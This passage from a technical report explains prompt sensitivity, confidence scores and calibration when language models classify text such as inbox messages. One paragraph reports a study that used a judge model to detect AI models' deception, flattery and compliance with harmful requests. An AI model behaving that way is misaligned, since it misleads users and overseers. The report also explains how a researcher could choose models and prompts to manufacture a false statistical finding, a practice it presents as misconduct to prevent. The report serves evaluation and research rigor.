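The second task was to rate 1,200 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on a six-level scale of truthfulness. Liu gave partial credit for near misses, and the average scores of the 20 prompts differed by at most 1.5 points for GPT-4o mini and 2.9 for Llama. Liu concludes that the model relies on its factual knowledge, so it gives the same answer, often a wrong one, however the prompt is worded.

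The evidence that verdicts survive a change of prompt is weak. When Liu counted only exact matches, pairs of prompts agreed on between 46% and 71% of statements. Partial-credit scores varied little between prompts, but this is little evidence that the models used any knowledge, because a constant answer would score almost as well. If the six levels are evenly spaced, a program that gives every statement the same middle rating is wrong by 1.5 levels out of a possible 5 on average, and scores 0.70. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.763 and Llama 0.709.

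Liu's remedy is to take a majority vote over several prompts. With greedy decoding, a prompt that leads the model to misread a message will do so on nearly every run, so voting over repeated runs can't correct the mistake, but another wording may avoid it. On TREC, two GPT-4o mini verdicts agreed about 71% of the time when each came from one prompt, nearly 90% when each was a vote over five prompts, and 95% with ten. Average accuracy rose by about 9%. Part of the gain in agreement may come from overlap, because two random sets of ten drawn from the same 20 prompts share five on average. Voting over ten prompts also requires ten times as many model calls.

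All the prompts came from one person. Several researchers writing independently would probably produce more varied wordings and more disagreement.

Rewording the input can change the answer too. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, and tested 34 models. On average, 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark, got more than one answer across the six wordings. That share would be lower with fewer wordings, as it is with fewer repeated runs. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions, but their ranking hardly changed. The study tested question answering rather than classification, and it changed the question but not the instruction, so the closest equivalent for the inbox company would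 be rewording the customers' messages.

### Sixty-four versions of a codebook

If borderline cases cause most of the changes, verdicts should vary most between prompts on the texts that people disagree about. Nakamura and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their comparison of human and model annotators. They split their prompt into six parts: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, classification rules, the label wording, a description of the source study and its data, and an instruction to reason step by step. Including or omitting each part gave 64 prompts. They ran all 64 on the same texts from 14 studies, using seven open models.

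For each text they computed the chance that two prompts drawn at random give different labels, which is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of prompts that gave the label "yes". If 48 of the 64 prompts return "yes", *p* is 0.75 and the chance is 37.5%. The table gives the averages, with the studies grouped by how well the three human coders agreed overall.

| Model | Higher-agreement studies: coders unanimous | Higher-agreement studies: coders split | Lower-agreement studies: coders unanimous | Lower-agreement studies: coders split |
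|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 16.5% | 5.5% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.7% | 13.5% | 4.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3% | 16.1% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.8% | 15.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.2% | 13.7% | 9.5% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 18.1% | 10.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.6% | 17.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% |

For six of the seven models, verdicts varied significantly more across prompts on texts the coders disagreed about than on texts they agreed about. The verdicts of Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model, varied about equally on both.

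Ambiguity seems to explain only part of the disagreement between prompts. In the higher-agreement studies, the three coders were unanimous on 565 texts and split on 135. Multiplying these counts by the rates for GPT-OSS shows that about half of its disagreement between prompts fell on the unanimous texts. In the other studies, the share was about a third. Three people can agree on an ambiguous text by chance, but this is still a lot of instability on texts that people seemed to find clear.

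The 64 prompts also differ in content, not just wording. Removing the classification rules takes away information that a human coder would also rely on, so some of these changes alter the task. An analysis of which parts helped supports this. Including the rules raised average agreement with the human coders by about 3.1 percentage points, the label wording by 1.6 and the role by 1.3. The other three parts added 0.6 points or less each.

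### How a prompt can change a research finding

Small differences in labels matter more when someone uses the labels to compare groups. Suppose the inbox company has 5,000 messages from each of two countries, and 1% of each set are threats. With one prompt, the model finds 80% of the threats and wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages in both countries, so it flags 139 messages in each and correctly shows no difference. A second wording makes the model more sensitive to swearing, which is more common in one country, and raises the false-positive rate there to 3%. The model now flags about 189 messages in that country and 139 in the other. This difference is statistically significant on a standard test (p ≈ 0.005), although the true rates are equal. Accuracy across both countries is only half a point lower with the second prompt, 97.3% instead of 97.8%.

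In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors occur. They collected 37 labeling tasks from published social-science datasets and ran 18 models with 199 prompts, five to seven per task, producing 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in group A than in group B", once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong when the model labels and human labels disagreed about whether a difference was significant or which way it went.

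| Source of labels | Finds a difference that human labels don't show | Misses a difference that human labels show | Reverses a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. Larger models had lower risks, so current models may do better than these, which date from 2025 and earlier.

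Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" to mean wrong conclusions, accidental or deliberate, caused by the choice of model, prompt or settings. A dishonest researcher who tried every combination of model and prompt could have found a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, the researcher could have hidden it for 98.1% of hypotheses and reversed it for 68.3%. With only the seven best models, the rates were still about 70% for false differences and 68% for hidden ones.

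Wording may not be the main cause of accidental errors. In an analysis of what predicted a wrong conclusion, the task and the closeness of the result to the significance threshold mattered far more than whether the prompt had solved examples and how detailed it was. Those two prompt features made up less than 1% of the explained variation. However, the analysis explained only 15% of the variation, and it included accuracy as a separate factor, which would absorb much of the benefit of a better prompt.

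The 31% also includes errors that have little to do with models. Any small change in the data can alter a conclusion near the threshold. Even when Baumann and colleagues used 1,000 correct human labels and no model labels, the overall risk was about 20%, because a sample of that size can miss differences that show up in the full dataset.

They tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels to reduce the errors:

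- A random sample of 100 human labels, used alone, kept false findings to around 10%. A sample this small also misses many real differences.
- Replacing some model labels with human ones, without further correction, left false findings at 30% or more.
- Statistical corrections that estimate the model's errors from the human labels brought false findings down to about the intended 5% in the best case. But they raised the rate of missed or reversed findings by up to 60 points.
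- Choosing the most accurate model on the human-labeled sample reduced the overall risk by about four points compared with always using GPT-4o.

Baumann and colleagues also ask researchers to commit to their models, prompts and settings in a public plan before labeling anything, and to report the result for every combination they try. This would make deliberate hacking harder, because readers could see how many combinations support the finding.

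### Noise to average away or an unfinished task

When two reasonable prompts give different verdicts, people can treat the effect of wording as measurement noise and average over several prompts, as Liu does. Or they can take the disagreement as a sign that the prompts don't fully specify the task, and rewrite the rule.

There is good evidence that some of the variation is noise. Reversing a codebook or swapping option names changed many verdicts, even though every written definition stayed the same. Ambiguous texts can't be the only cause of wrong conclusions, because Baumann and colleagues still found high error rates after removing every text on which annotators disagreed. They also found no correlation between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. This does not contradict Nakamura and colleagues, since removing the disputed texts left little variation in human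 agreement, which would make any correlation hard to detect.

There is also strong evidence that verdicts change with wording because prompts leave the task underspecified. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compared minimal prompts with full instructions on ten models and seven tasks, using ten wordings of each. The full instructions gave higher accuracy and less variation between wordings, and adding solved examples removed most of the sensitivity caused by vague prompts. Liu's best and worst TREC prompts both list the categories without defining them, so a model has to guess the boundary between "entity" and "description".

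A clearer codebook helps a model only if the model can follow it. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague codebook, Krippendorff's alpha among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 in agreement with the humans. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions.

He's study supports both interpretations. Going from label names alone to a codebook with clear definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised average macro-F1 from 0.457 to 0.633, but reversing the order of that codebook's entries changed 21.2% of predictions.

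Averaging verdicts across prompts too early can hide a decision the company needs to make. Suppose a customer writes, "Last year I nearly hit one of your drivers." The rule covers threats but doesn't mention past violence, and the model answers "high risk" on 11 of 20 prompts. A majority vote would produce a steady verdict, but that verdict would depend on how the 20 prompts happened to be worded. The company should first decide whether past violence counts and add that to the rule. If the verdict still varies across prompts, the variation is more likely to be noise, and a vote is a reasonable way to reduce it.

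Some messages will stay ambiguous under any usable rule. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of forcing a label on these messages. If 150 of 10,000 messages are clearly high risk and another 60 are ambiguous, the company would report that between 1.5% and 2.1% of its messages are high risk.

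## Where the confidence score comes from

A confidence score lets software treat a borderline message differently from a clear one. Before choosing a threshold, a developer needs to know what probability the score represents and how the system obtained it.

### What the number is a probability of

Consider again the customer who threatened to come to the office. A perfectly informed reader could honestly attach any of these numbers to the label "high risk":

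| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| The message meets the company's written rule | 0.95 |
| A specialist picked at random would label it "high risk" | 0.33 |
| The sender will hurt someone | 0.02 |

A confidence score is the probability that a verdict is right by a particular standard, so it depends on the standard. When a company gives a model a rule for labeling its inbox and asks how likely a label is to be correct, the model judges the label against that rule, and 0.95 is a sensible reply. If the company later compares the scores with specialists' labels, the same 0.95 will look far too high.

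Some scores measure severity rather than the chance that a verdict is right. AWS's *Score definitions*, which covers the safety checks in Amazon's Bedrock service, defines a severity score as how strongly the content matches a category such as hate or violence, and distinguishes this from the model's confidence. A mild insult could therefore have a low severity score even if the model classifies it as an insult with complete confidence. Bedrock's filter for sensitive information returns a confidence score that measures certainty, so a developer who uses both can't interpret the two scores the same way.

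### Converting "no, 0.95"

With two labels, a program often needs the probability of the *positive* label, the one it is looking for. If the model states a confidence *c* in its verdict, the conversion is:

P(positive) = c if the verdict is the positive label, and 1 − c if it is the other label

For a yes-or-no question, "no" with 0.95 confidence means a 0.05 probability of "yes", while "yes" with 0.55 confidence means a 0.55 probability. Jevals shows both the confidence and the probability of "yes" for a reply from Jev. Asked whether a customer wanted a refund, Jev answered "no" with 0.93 confidence, which is a 0.07 probability of "yes".

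Confusing the two can make a good model look terrible. Suppose the inbox model labels four messages, all correctly:

| Message | Verdict | Stated confidence | P(high risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | High risk | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Threat | High risk | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Harmless | Not high risk | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Harmless | Not high risk | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The converted probabilities rank both threats above both harmless messages, so their AUC is a perfect 1. Computing AUC from the stated confidence instead gives 0, the worst possible result, because both harmless messages have higher confidence than both threats. Software that alerts security staff whenever the stated confidence exceeds 0.80, regardless of the label, would raise two false alarms and miss a threat.

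*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tests nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini, and argues that this confusion accounts for part of the bad reputation of stated confidence. That is plausible for studies that needed a probability for the positive label, but it doesn't apply to studies that compared stated confidence with the share of correct verdicts, since that comparison needs no conversion.

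The conversion can also expose a contradiction. If a model answers "high risk, 0.30", the conversion gives "high risk" a probability of 0.30, which makes the other label more likely than the one the model chose. This was rare in the data Sun, Sun and Geng collected, where more than 97% of the stated values were at least 0.5. With more than two labels, the conversion is incomplete, because an answer such as "Billing, 0.60" doesn't specify how the remaining 0.40 is divided among the other teams.

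### Scores the model writes

The simplest confidence score is verbalized confidence, a number that the model writes when asked, as in the inbox prompt. It takes one model call. For example, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a prompt for a short answer followed by a score from 0 to 100 in a JSON field.

Cook and Song tested placing the confidence score both before and after the label. If the label comes first, the model can take it into account when it writes the score. Otherwise, the model scores a verdict it hasn't written yet, then chooses a label with that score already in the text. When a reply contained no readable score, Cook and Song counted it as 100% confident. A company should probably escalate such replies instead, because otherwise replies with formatting errors will pass every confidence threshold.

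With a verbal scale, the model chooses a phrase and the researcher converts it to a number. Cook and Song's five phrases stood for 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. "Not at all confident" therefore meant 20%, which is odd with two labels because it implies an 80% chance that the other label is right. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoids this by printing a range beside each of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). It shows the model its earlier answer in a separate request, so this method takes two calls.

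A model can write a probability for every label. In *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (2025), Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B assess each label, look for errors in that assessment, and then estimate the probability that the label was correct. The label with the highest probability became the verdict. This fits in one call, though the reply is much longer.

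For ordered labels, they then adjusted the confidence so that probability on nearby levels counts more than probability on distant ones:

adjusted confidence = sum of (C × W) / sum of C, where W = 1 / (1 + distance from the verdict)

*C* is the probability that the model wrote for a level. Suppose the levels run from 0 to 4 and the model gives level 4 a probability of 0.60. If the other 0.40 is on level 3, the adjusted confidence is 0.60 + 0.40 × 1/2 = 0.80. If it is on level 0, the adjusted confidence is 0.60 + 0.40 × 1/5 = 0.68. Both are higher than 0.60, the model's estimate of the probability that level 4 is correct, because the adjusted score reflects how close the verdict probably is to the right level rather than the probability that it is exactly right.

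### Scores from the label's tokens

The caller can take the confidence score from the probabilities the model used to choose its label, instead of having the model write a number. Providers that share these probabilities usually return them as natural logarithms, called *log probabilities* or "logprobs", and the caller converts them back. A log probability of −0.87 is a probability of 0.42.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.42 to "high", 0.28 to "not" and 0.30 to all other tokens. Dividing each label's probability by the two labels' total, 0.70, gives a confidence score of 0.60 for "high risk" and 0.40 for "not high risk". This requires only one call to the model. Before dividing, the caller should add up the probabilities of variants such as "high", "High" and " high" with a leading space, which a model treats as different tokens.

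Labels of several tokens need a rule for combining the probabilities. Cook and Song compared several. In each formula below, *L* is the sum of the log probabilities of a label's tokens and *n* is the number of tokens:

- **Total likelihood:** score = L
- **Length normalization:** score = L / n
- **A milder length penalty, which Google researchers devised for translation:** score = L / ((5 + n) / 6)^0.6

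For all three, the probability of a label is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all labels. The *probability tree* instead uses the probabilities that masking produces, rescaling at every branch and multiplying the results along the path to each label.

One hotel review shows how much the choice of confidence score matters. The guest wrote, "Breakfast took an hour. Otherwise an ordinary stay." The model gave "neutral" a probability of 0.30 and "very" 0.60. After "very", it gave "positive" 0.10 and "negative" 0.05.

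| Label | Total likelihood | Length normalization | Milder penalty | Probability tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very positive | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| very negative | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| neutral | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

From identical token probabilities, the confidence in "neutral" ranges from 0.33 to 0.77. Only the probability tree changes the verdict, as masking did.

Total likelihood tends to favor short labels, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Length normalization corrects for this but can overcorrect. Suppose the first token of a four-token label has a probability of 0.10 and the other three are almost certain to follow. The label's normalized value is the fourth root of 0.10, or about 0.56, which is higher than that of a one-token label with a probability of 0.50. Cook and Song therefore also tried scoring only the tokens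 at which labels branch, so that predictable endings don't count. This cut the number of decoding steps by 88% to 96% on their three largest label sets and worked about as well as scoring full labels. Gen-Z, a 2024 method that they describe, instead computes how likely the input text is given each label, so every label's score covers the same tokens.

### Asking the model whether its verdict is true

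Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a readout called *P(True)*. It takes two calls. The first produces a verdict. The second shows the same model the input and that verdict, asks whether the verdict is true or false, and reads the token probabilities:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of each word's common spellings, then divides the total for the chosen word by the total for both words. If the totals are 0.64 for "True" and 0.16 for "False", the confidence in "True" is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.80. The score is confidence in the verdict, so if the verdict was "not high risk" with a score of 0.80, the probability of "high risk" is 0.20.

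Having a model check its own verdict can catch a slip, but if the model labels polite threats as harmless, it will probably approve those mistakes when it checks them.

### Agreement among samples

Because a model's verdict can vary between runs, the caller can sample several replies to the same input and measure how often they agree. The caller takes the majority label as the verdict, and the confidence score is that label's votes divided by the number of valid replies. Cook and Song sampled ten replies per input, so seven votes gave a confidence of 0.70. If two replies were unusable, they divided by eight. According to Box (2026), its document-extraction tool, Box Extract, similarly sends a language model the same request several times and treats consistent responses as a sign of high confidence.

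This score estimates how often the model would return the label at the chosen temperature, not how often the label is right. In the earlier example, "high" had a raw score of 2 and "not" had 0. With those scores, all ten samples will be "high risk" about 28% of the time at a temperature of 1, but about 83% of the time at 0.5. Lowering the temperature produces many more scores of 1.00 without adding any information about the message.

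A confidence score can also come from combining answers to different questions about the same case. Sun, Sun and Geng used either ten paraphrases of the prompt or ten narrower yes-or-no questions. They combined the ten scores by averaging or by logistic regression, which learns from labeled cases how much weight to give each score. Averaging works badly when high scores support the positive label on some questions and the negative label on others. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a high score for shared words pointed to the negative label, so it canceled out evidence from other questions. Logistic regression can give such a question a negative weight, but it needs reference labels.

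### The output of a typed decision model

A typed decision model returns its probabilities in one call, and their meaning depends on the question type. For a yes-or-no question, the model returns the probability of "yes", so a caller who wants the confidence in a "no" verdict has to subtract that number from 1.

A rating can also include an expected level, which is an average position on the scale. In an example from Jevals, Jev rated a customer's mood on four levels from "Calm" to "Angry" and returned "Frustrated" with a probability of 0.66 and an expected level of 2.34. If the levels run from 0 to 3 and the remaining 0.34 is on "Angry", the expected level is 2 × 0.66 + 3 × 0.34 = 2.34. The expected level estimates how frustrated the customer is, and only the 0.66 measures confidence in the label.

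Here are the requirements of each readout:

| Readout | Model calls per case | Works if the provider hides token probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Written number or phrase | 1, or 2 if the caller asks separately | Yes |
| Written probability for every label | 1 | Yes |
| Single-token label probabilities | 1 | No |
| Multi-token label probabilities | 1, plus extra decoding steps | No |
| P(True) | 2 | No |
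| Agreement among samples | Often 10 | Yes |
| Typed decision model | 1 | Yes, because it returns its own probabilities |

Early studies disagreed about whether to take confidence from token probabilities, a written score, or agreement among samples. Kadavath and colleagues reported that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, made token probabilities less well calibrated. This encouraged researchers to ask for a written score instead. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that written scores were better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples, but *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that agreement among samples was better than written scores.

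Later work weakened the case for any general ranking of readouts. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that which readout is better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same. Cook and Song also point out that most earlier studies used factual questions, where a model is unsure because it lacks knowledge. In classification, the uncertainty comes more from ambiguous cases.

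### What providers expose

Anyone who runs an open model can read all its token probabilities. Access to closed models' probabilities is less consistent and has become more limited for some of the newest models.

OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an early version of this access, in which the caller received the log probability of each token the model wrote, plus up to five likely alternatives at each position. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user got a request for the top 20 tokens to work on GPT-4.1 nano. This is enough for short lists of single-token labels but not for the probability tree, because if the model writes "neutral", the caller may see the probability of "very" but can't see what would have followed it.

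Log probabilities are harder to get from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an OpenAI error message that says reasoning models don't support them. The developer who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* could get them from those two models by turning reasoning off, but received an empty list whenever the request also used a JSON schema. A company with that setup would have to choose between a guaranteed format and a confidence score from the label's tokens.

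GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't support log probabilities or a custom temperature, and callers can't turn its reasoning off, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). They can still ask it for a written score or sample it repeatedly at whatever temperature OpenAI has set. The changelog lists no change to log probabilities for GPT-6 Sol or Luna, so developers have to test whether each model supports them. Developers can also get probabilities from the Decisions API, which uses a system built with Luna.

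Google's developer forum has similar complaints about an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user's request failed with a message that the model didn't support log probabilities. Some Gemini models apparently do return them, because the Python package *llm-structured-confidence 0.4.5* reads label probabilities from the JSON output of both OpenAI and Gemini models. Anthropic's API couldn't return Claude's token probabilities in 2025, and its October 2026 version also rejects temperature settings.

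Even full access to label probabilities would be less useful for a model that reasons first. Suppose the model's reasoning about a message concludes "this is a threat" in 70% of runs and "the customer is only venting" in the other 30%. The conclusion is already in the text when the model writes its label, so a caller who reads one run might see a probability of 0.99 for whichever label matches that conclusion. Sampling ten full runs and taking the share that conclude "this is a threat" would give a score near 0.70, but would take ten times the compute.

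### Whether a written score reports anything inside the model

Many developers rely on the confidence score the model writes because token probabilities are often unavailable. Skeptics doubt that the model is reporting its confidence at all when it writes this number. Language models learn to continue text the way people would, and when people write "90% sure", the number reflects their own knowledge and habits. A model could learn which numbers usually appear in such sentences without learning how often its own answers are wrong.

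GPT-5 nano's behavior in tests by Sun, Sun and Geng fits that view. It gave almost the same confidence score to every case in all three datasets, though only 62% to 66% of its verdicts were right, so the score was little help in telling easy cases from hard ones. The other models did vary their scores, so this result alone doesn't show that written scores are uninformative in general.

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) describes a more direct test, which traces a score back to the training data. The method retrieves ten training samples that resemble the question and answer, and ten that resemble the request for confidence and the reply, then estimates how strongly each group influenced the written score. The second group should have more influence on a model that mainly copies confident phrasing.

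The best evidence against pure imitation, in which a model makes up a plausible number only when asked, comes from studying models' internal representations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a representation of confidence forms while the model is still answering, before it receives any request for a rating. The model stores this representation and retrieves it when it writes the score. The stored representation also explains much of the variation in written scores that the answer's token probabilities don't explain.

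A confidence score can depend on something inside the model and still be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is wrong. For example, a model might learn from human writing that obscure questions go with low confidence, and apply that rule while answering. It therefore matters whether the internal signal tracks the model's errors, and whether the written number reflects that signal.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of Gemma 3 4B, argues that models have a useful confidence signal but lose it when they write the score. In that model, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers substantially better than written confidence did. The paper cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that a model's internal signals for calibration and for written confidence point in unrelated directions. Another study it cites identified circuits inside a model that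 raise the written confidence of wrong answers. If this account is right, a model whose written score is unreliable may still have better information internally.

Training can change what a confidence score reflects. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* describes a method that rewards models for giving calibrated confidence along with their answers. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined a model after training on written confidence. In the quarter of examples where the training's effect inside the model was most localized, written confidence had moved by 0.207 on average, compared with 0.111 in the quarter where it was least localized. The paper takes this as evidence that the model had learned to derive a score from its reasoning rather than just a format, but cautions that the score need not be a calibrated probability.

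Much of this evidence comes from question answering. A signal that a fact is unfamiliar may not help when classifying a message like "I know where you park", because the model can understand every word and still not know which label the company's rule requires.

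## Calibration: whether stated confidence matches the share of correct answers

A confidence score is calibrated if verdicts with that score are right as often as the score implies. Of all the verdicts with a score of 0.90, for example, 90% should be right. For every score *c*:

P(verdict is right, given confidence *c*) = *c*

A model is *overconfident* where its scores are higher than the share of correct verdicts, and *underconfident* where they are lower. Calibration is always defined over a particular set of cases, so a model can be calibrated on one company's messages but not on another's.

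### Measuring the gap

Suppose a company has reference labels for 1,000 verdicts, and its model used only three confidence levels.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 85% | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 75% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 60% | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The last column adds up to 0.065, which is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). With *N* verdicts in total and *n* in each group, the formula is:

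ECE = sum over groups of (n / N) × |share right − average confidence|

Real scores take many values, so researchers usually sort them into ten *bins* of equal width and treat each bin as a group.

A *reliability diagram* shows the same gaps, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct verdicts on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal. In this example, the points for 0.95 and 0.80 lie below the diagonal because the model is overconfident at those levels, and the point for 0.60 lies on it.

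Comparing only average confidence with accuracy is riskier, because underconfidence in one group can offset overconfidence in another. Here average confidence is 0.835 and accuracy is 0.77. The difference, 0.065, equals the ECE only because no group is underconfident. If 80% of the verdicts at 0.60 confidence had been right, the difference would fall to 0.025 while ECE rose to 0.105.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between each verdict's confidence and its outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At a confidence of 0.95, the squared difference is 0.0025 for a right verdict and 0.9025 for a wrong one. The 1,000 verdicts have a Brier score of 0.174.

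A model gets the lowest expected Brier score when its confidence equals its true chance of being right. Statisticians call a measure with this property a *proper scoring rule*. The 500 verdicts at 0.95 have an average penalty of 0.1375. If the model had given them all a confidence of 0.85, the average penalty would have been 0.1275, the lowest possible with a single confidence value.

The Brier score splits into three parts:

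Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

0.174 = 0.006 − 0.009 + 0.177

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. *Resolution* measures how much accuracy differs between the groups. *Uncertainty* depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.77 × 0.23 here. ECE does not measure resolution. If the model gave all 1,000 verdicts a score of 0.77, its ECE would fall to zero, although the company could no longer tell stronger verdicts from weaker ones. Its Brier score would worsen slightly to 0.177.

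A weakness of the Brier score is that it also depends on how hard the task is. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) had Jev 1.13 choose the better of two responses. Its Brier score was 0.008 on a set of questions about facts and 0.169 on a set about alignment. Most of that difference comes from accuracy, which was about 100% on the first set and 78% on the second. On the second set, a constant confidence of 0.78 would have given a Brier score of 0.172, so by this measure Jev's varying confidence was hardly more informative than a constant.

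### What a low ECE can hide

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a bin. Suppose half the verdicts in the bin from 0.90 to 1.00 have a confidence of 0.92 and are right 98% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and are right 92% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so it adds nothing to ECE, even though the more confident verdicts are less accurate.

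Narrower bins would reveal this, but each would hold fewer verdicts and so be noisier. If a bin holds ten verdicts that each have a true 80% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.80, though exactly right, will still differ from the observed share of correct answers by about 10 points on average. ECE counts every difference as positive, so the noise doesn't average out, and a small test makes any model look worse calibrated than it is. It is more useful to compare a model's ECE with the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same number of cases.

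A low ECE can also hide overconfidence on the label that matters most. In the inbox company's first test, the model marked 200 messages "high risk", 80 of them correctly, and cleared 9,800, of which 9,780 were harmless. Suppose it gives every "high risk" verdict a confidence of 0.85 and every cleared message 0.99. The "high risk" verdicts are right only 40% of the time, 45 points below their stated confidence, but they make up only 2% of all verdicts. ECE is therefore 0.02 × 0.45 + 0.98 × 0.008, or about 0.017, which is low. The company should compute ECE separately for each label.

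Expected calibration error (ECE) usually tests only the chosen label's probability. If a model gives a support ticket 0.60 for "billing", 0.35 for "technical" and 0.05 for "sales", ECE uses only the 0.60. Software that sends a copy of each ticket to the second most likely team also relies on the 0.35, which could be badly wrong without affecting ECE.

### Pooled datasets and base rates

Errors can also cancel between datasets. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested the open model Laya on 1,065 items. ECE was 0.073 for all items together but averaged 0.143 when computed separately for each type of question. Laya was underconfident by 5 points on questions with three to five options and overconfident by 22 points on those with eleven or more. Some of the increase in ECE is probably noise, because the average gives a group of 25 items as much weight as one of 700.

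Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, found a larger difference between pooled ECE and ECE on single benchmarks. They used Jev 1.13 to detect ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models' output, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. On the 31 benchmarks that suited a general yes-or-no question, pooled ECE was 0.047. The median for a single benchmark was 0.168, while a perfectly calibrated model would get 0.074 from noise alone. On 24 of the 31, a perfectly calibrated model would have less than a 5% chance of an ECE that high.

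Jev's calibration error came mostly from misjudged base rates. Its average probability differed from the true share of bad behavior in a benchmark by a median of 12.5 percentage points, too high on some benchmarks and too low on others. Many of the reference labels came from other language models, but that doesn't seem to explain the error, because 6 of the 8 benchmarks with better-checked labels also had more calibration error than chance would produce.

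These results support Molas's argument that no vendor can promise calibration on unseen data. In the earlier base-rate example, the same model's alarms were right 67% of the time when 10% of messages were threats, but 15% of the time when 1% were. If the model gave its alarms the same score at two companies with these rates, the score would be wrong for at least one.

*TypedBench* (2026) found that the same model could be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another, so a single confidence correction for the whole model may not be enough.

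### Why predicting text can produce calibrated answers

In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, a language model predicts each next token in a very large collection of text. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A model with only this training is called a *base model*.

The logarithmic penalty is another proper scoring rule. If a model assigns a probability of 0.70 to answers that are right 60% of the time, its average penalty is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.60 cuts the penalty to 0.673. Training that reduces the penalty should therefore also reduce miscalibration, at least for single-token answers.

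Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this argument to longer answers. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" contain different tokens but mean the same thing, so they group possible answers by meaning and define confidence as the total probability of the likeliest group. Their explanation has three steps:

1. A model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of the kind "whenever confidence is 0.70, lower it to 0.60" would reduce its penalty. They prove this.
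2. Pretraining makes any such improvement that the model can easily learn. This is an assumption with some theoretical support.
3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict how its own answers will be distributed before it writes the first token. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, the model has to change its probabilities from the first word. They prove a weaker version of this.

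The model doesn't need to know the right answer. It only needs to know how likely it is to give each answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, with models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and took the share of answers that matched the most common one as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a few words or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even the smallest ones. More accurate models were no better calibrated. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary a lot on the questions it can't answer reliably.

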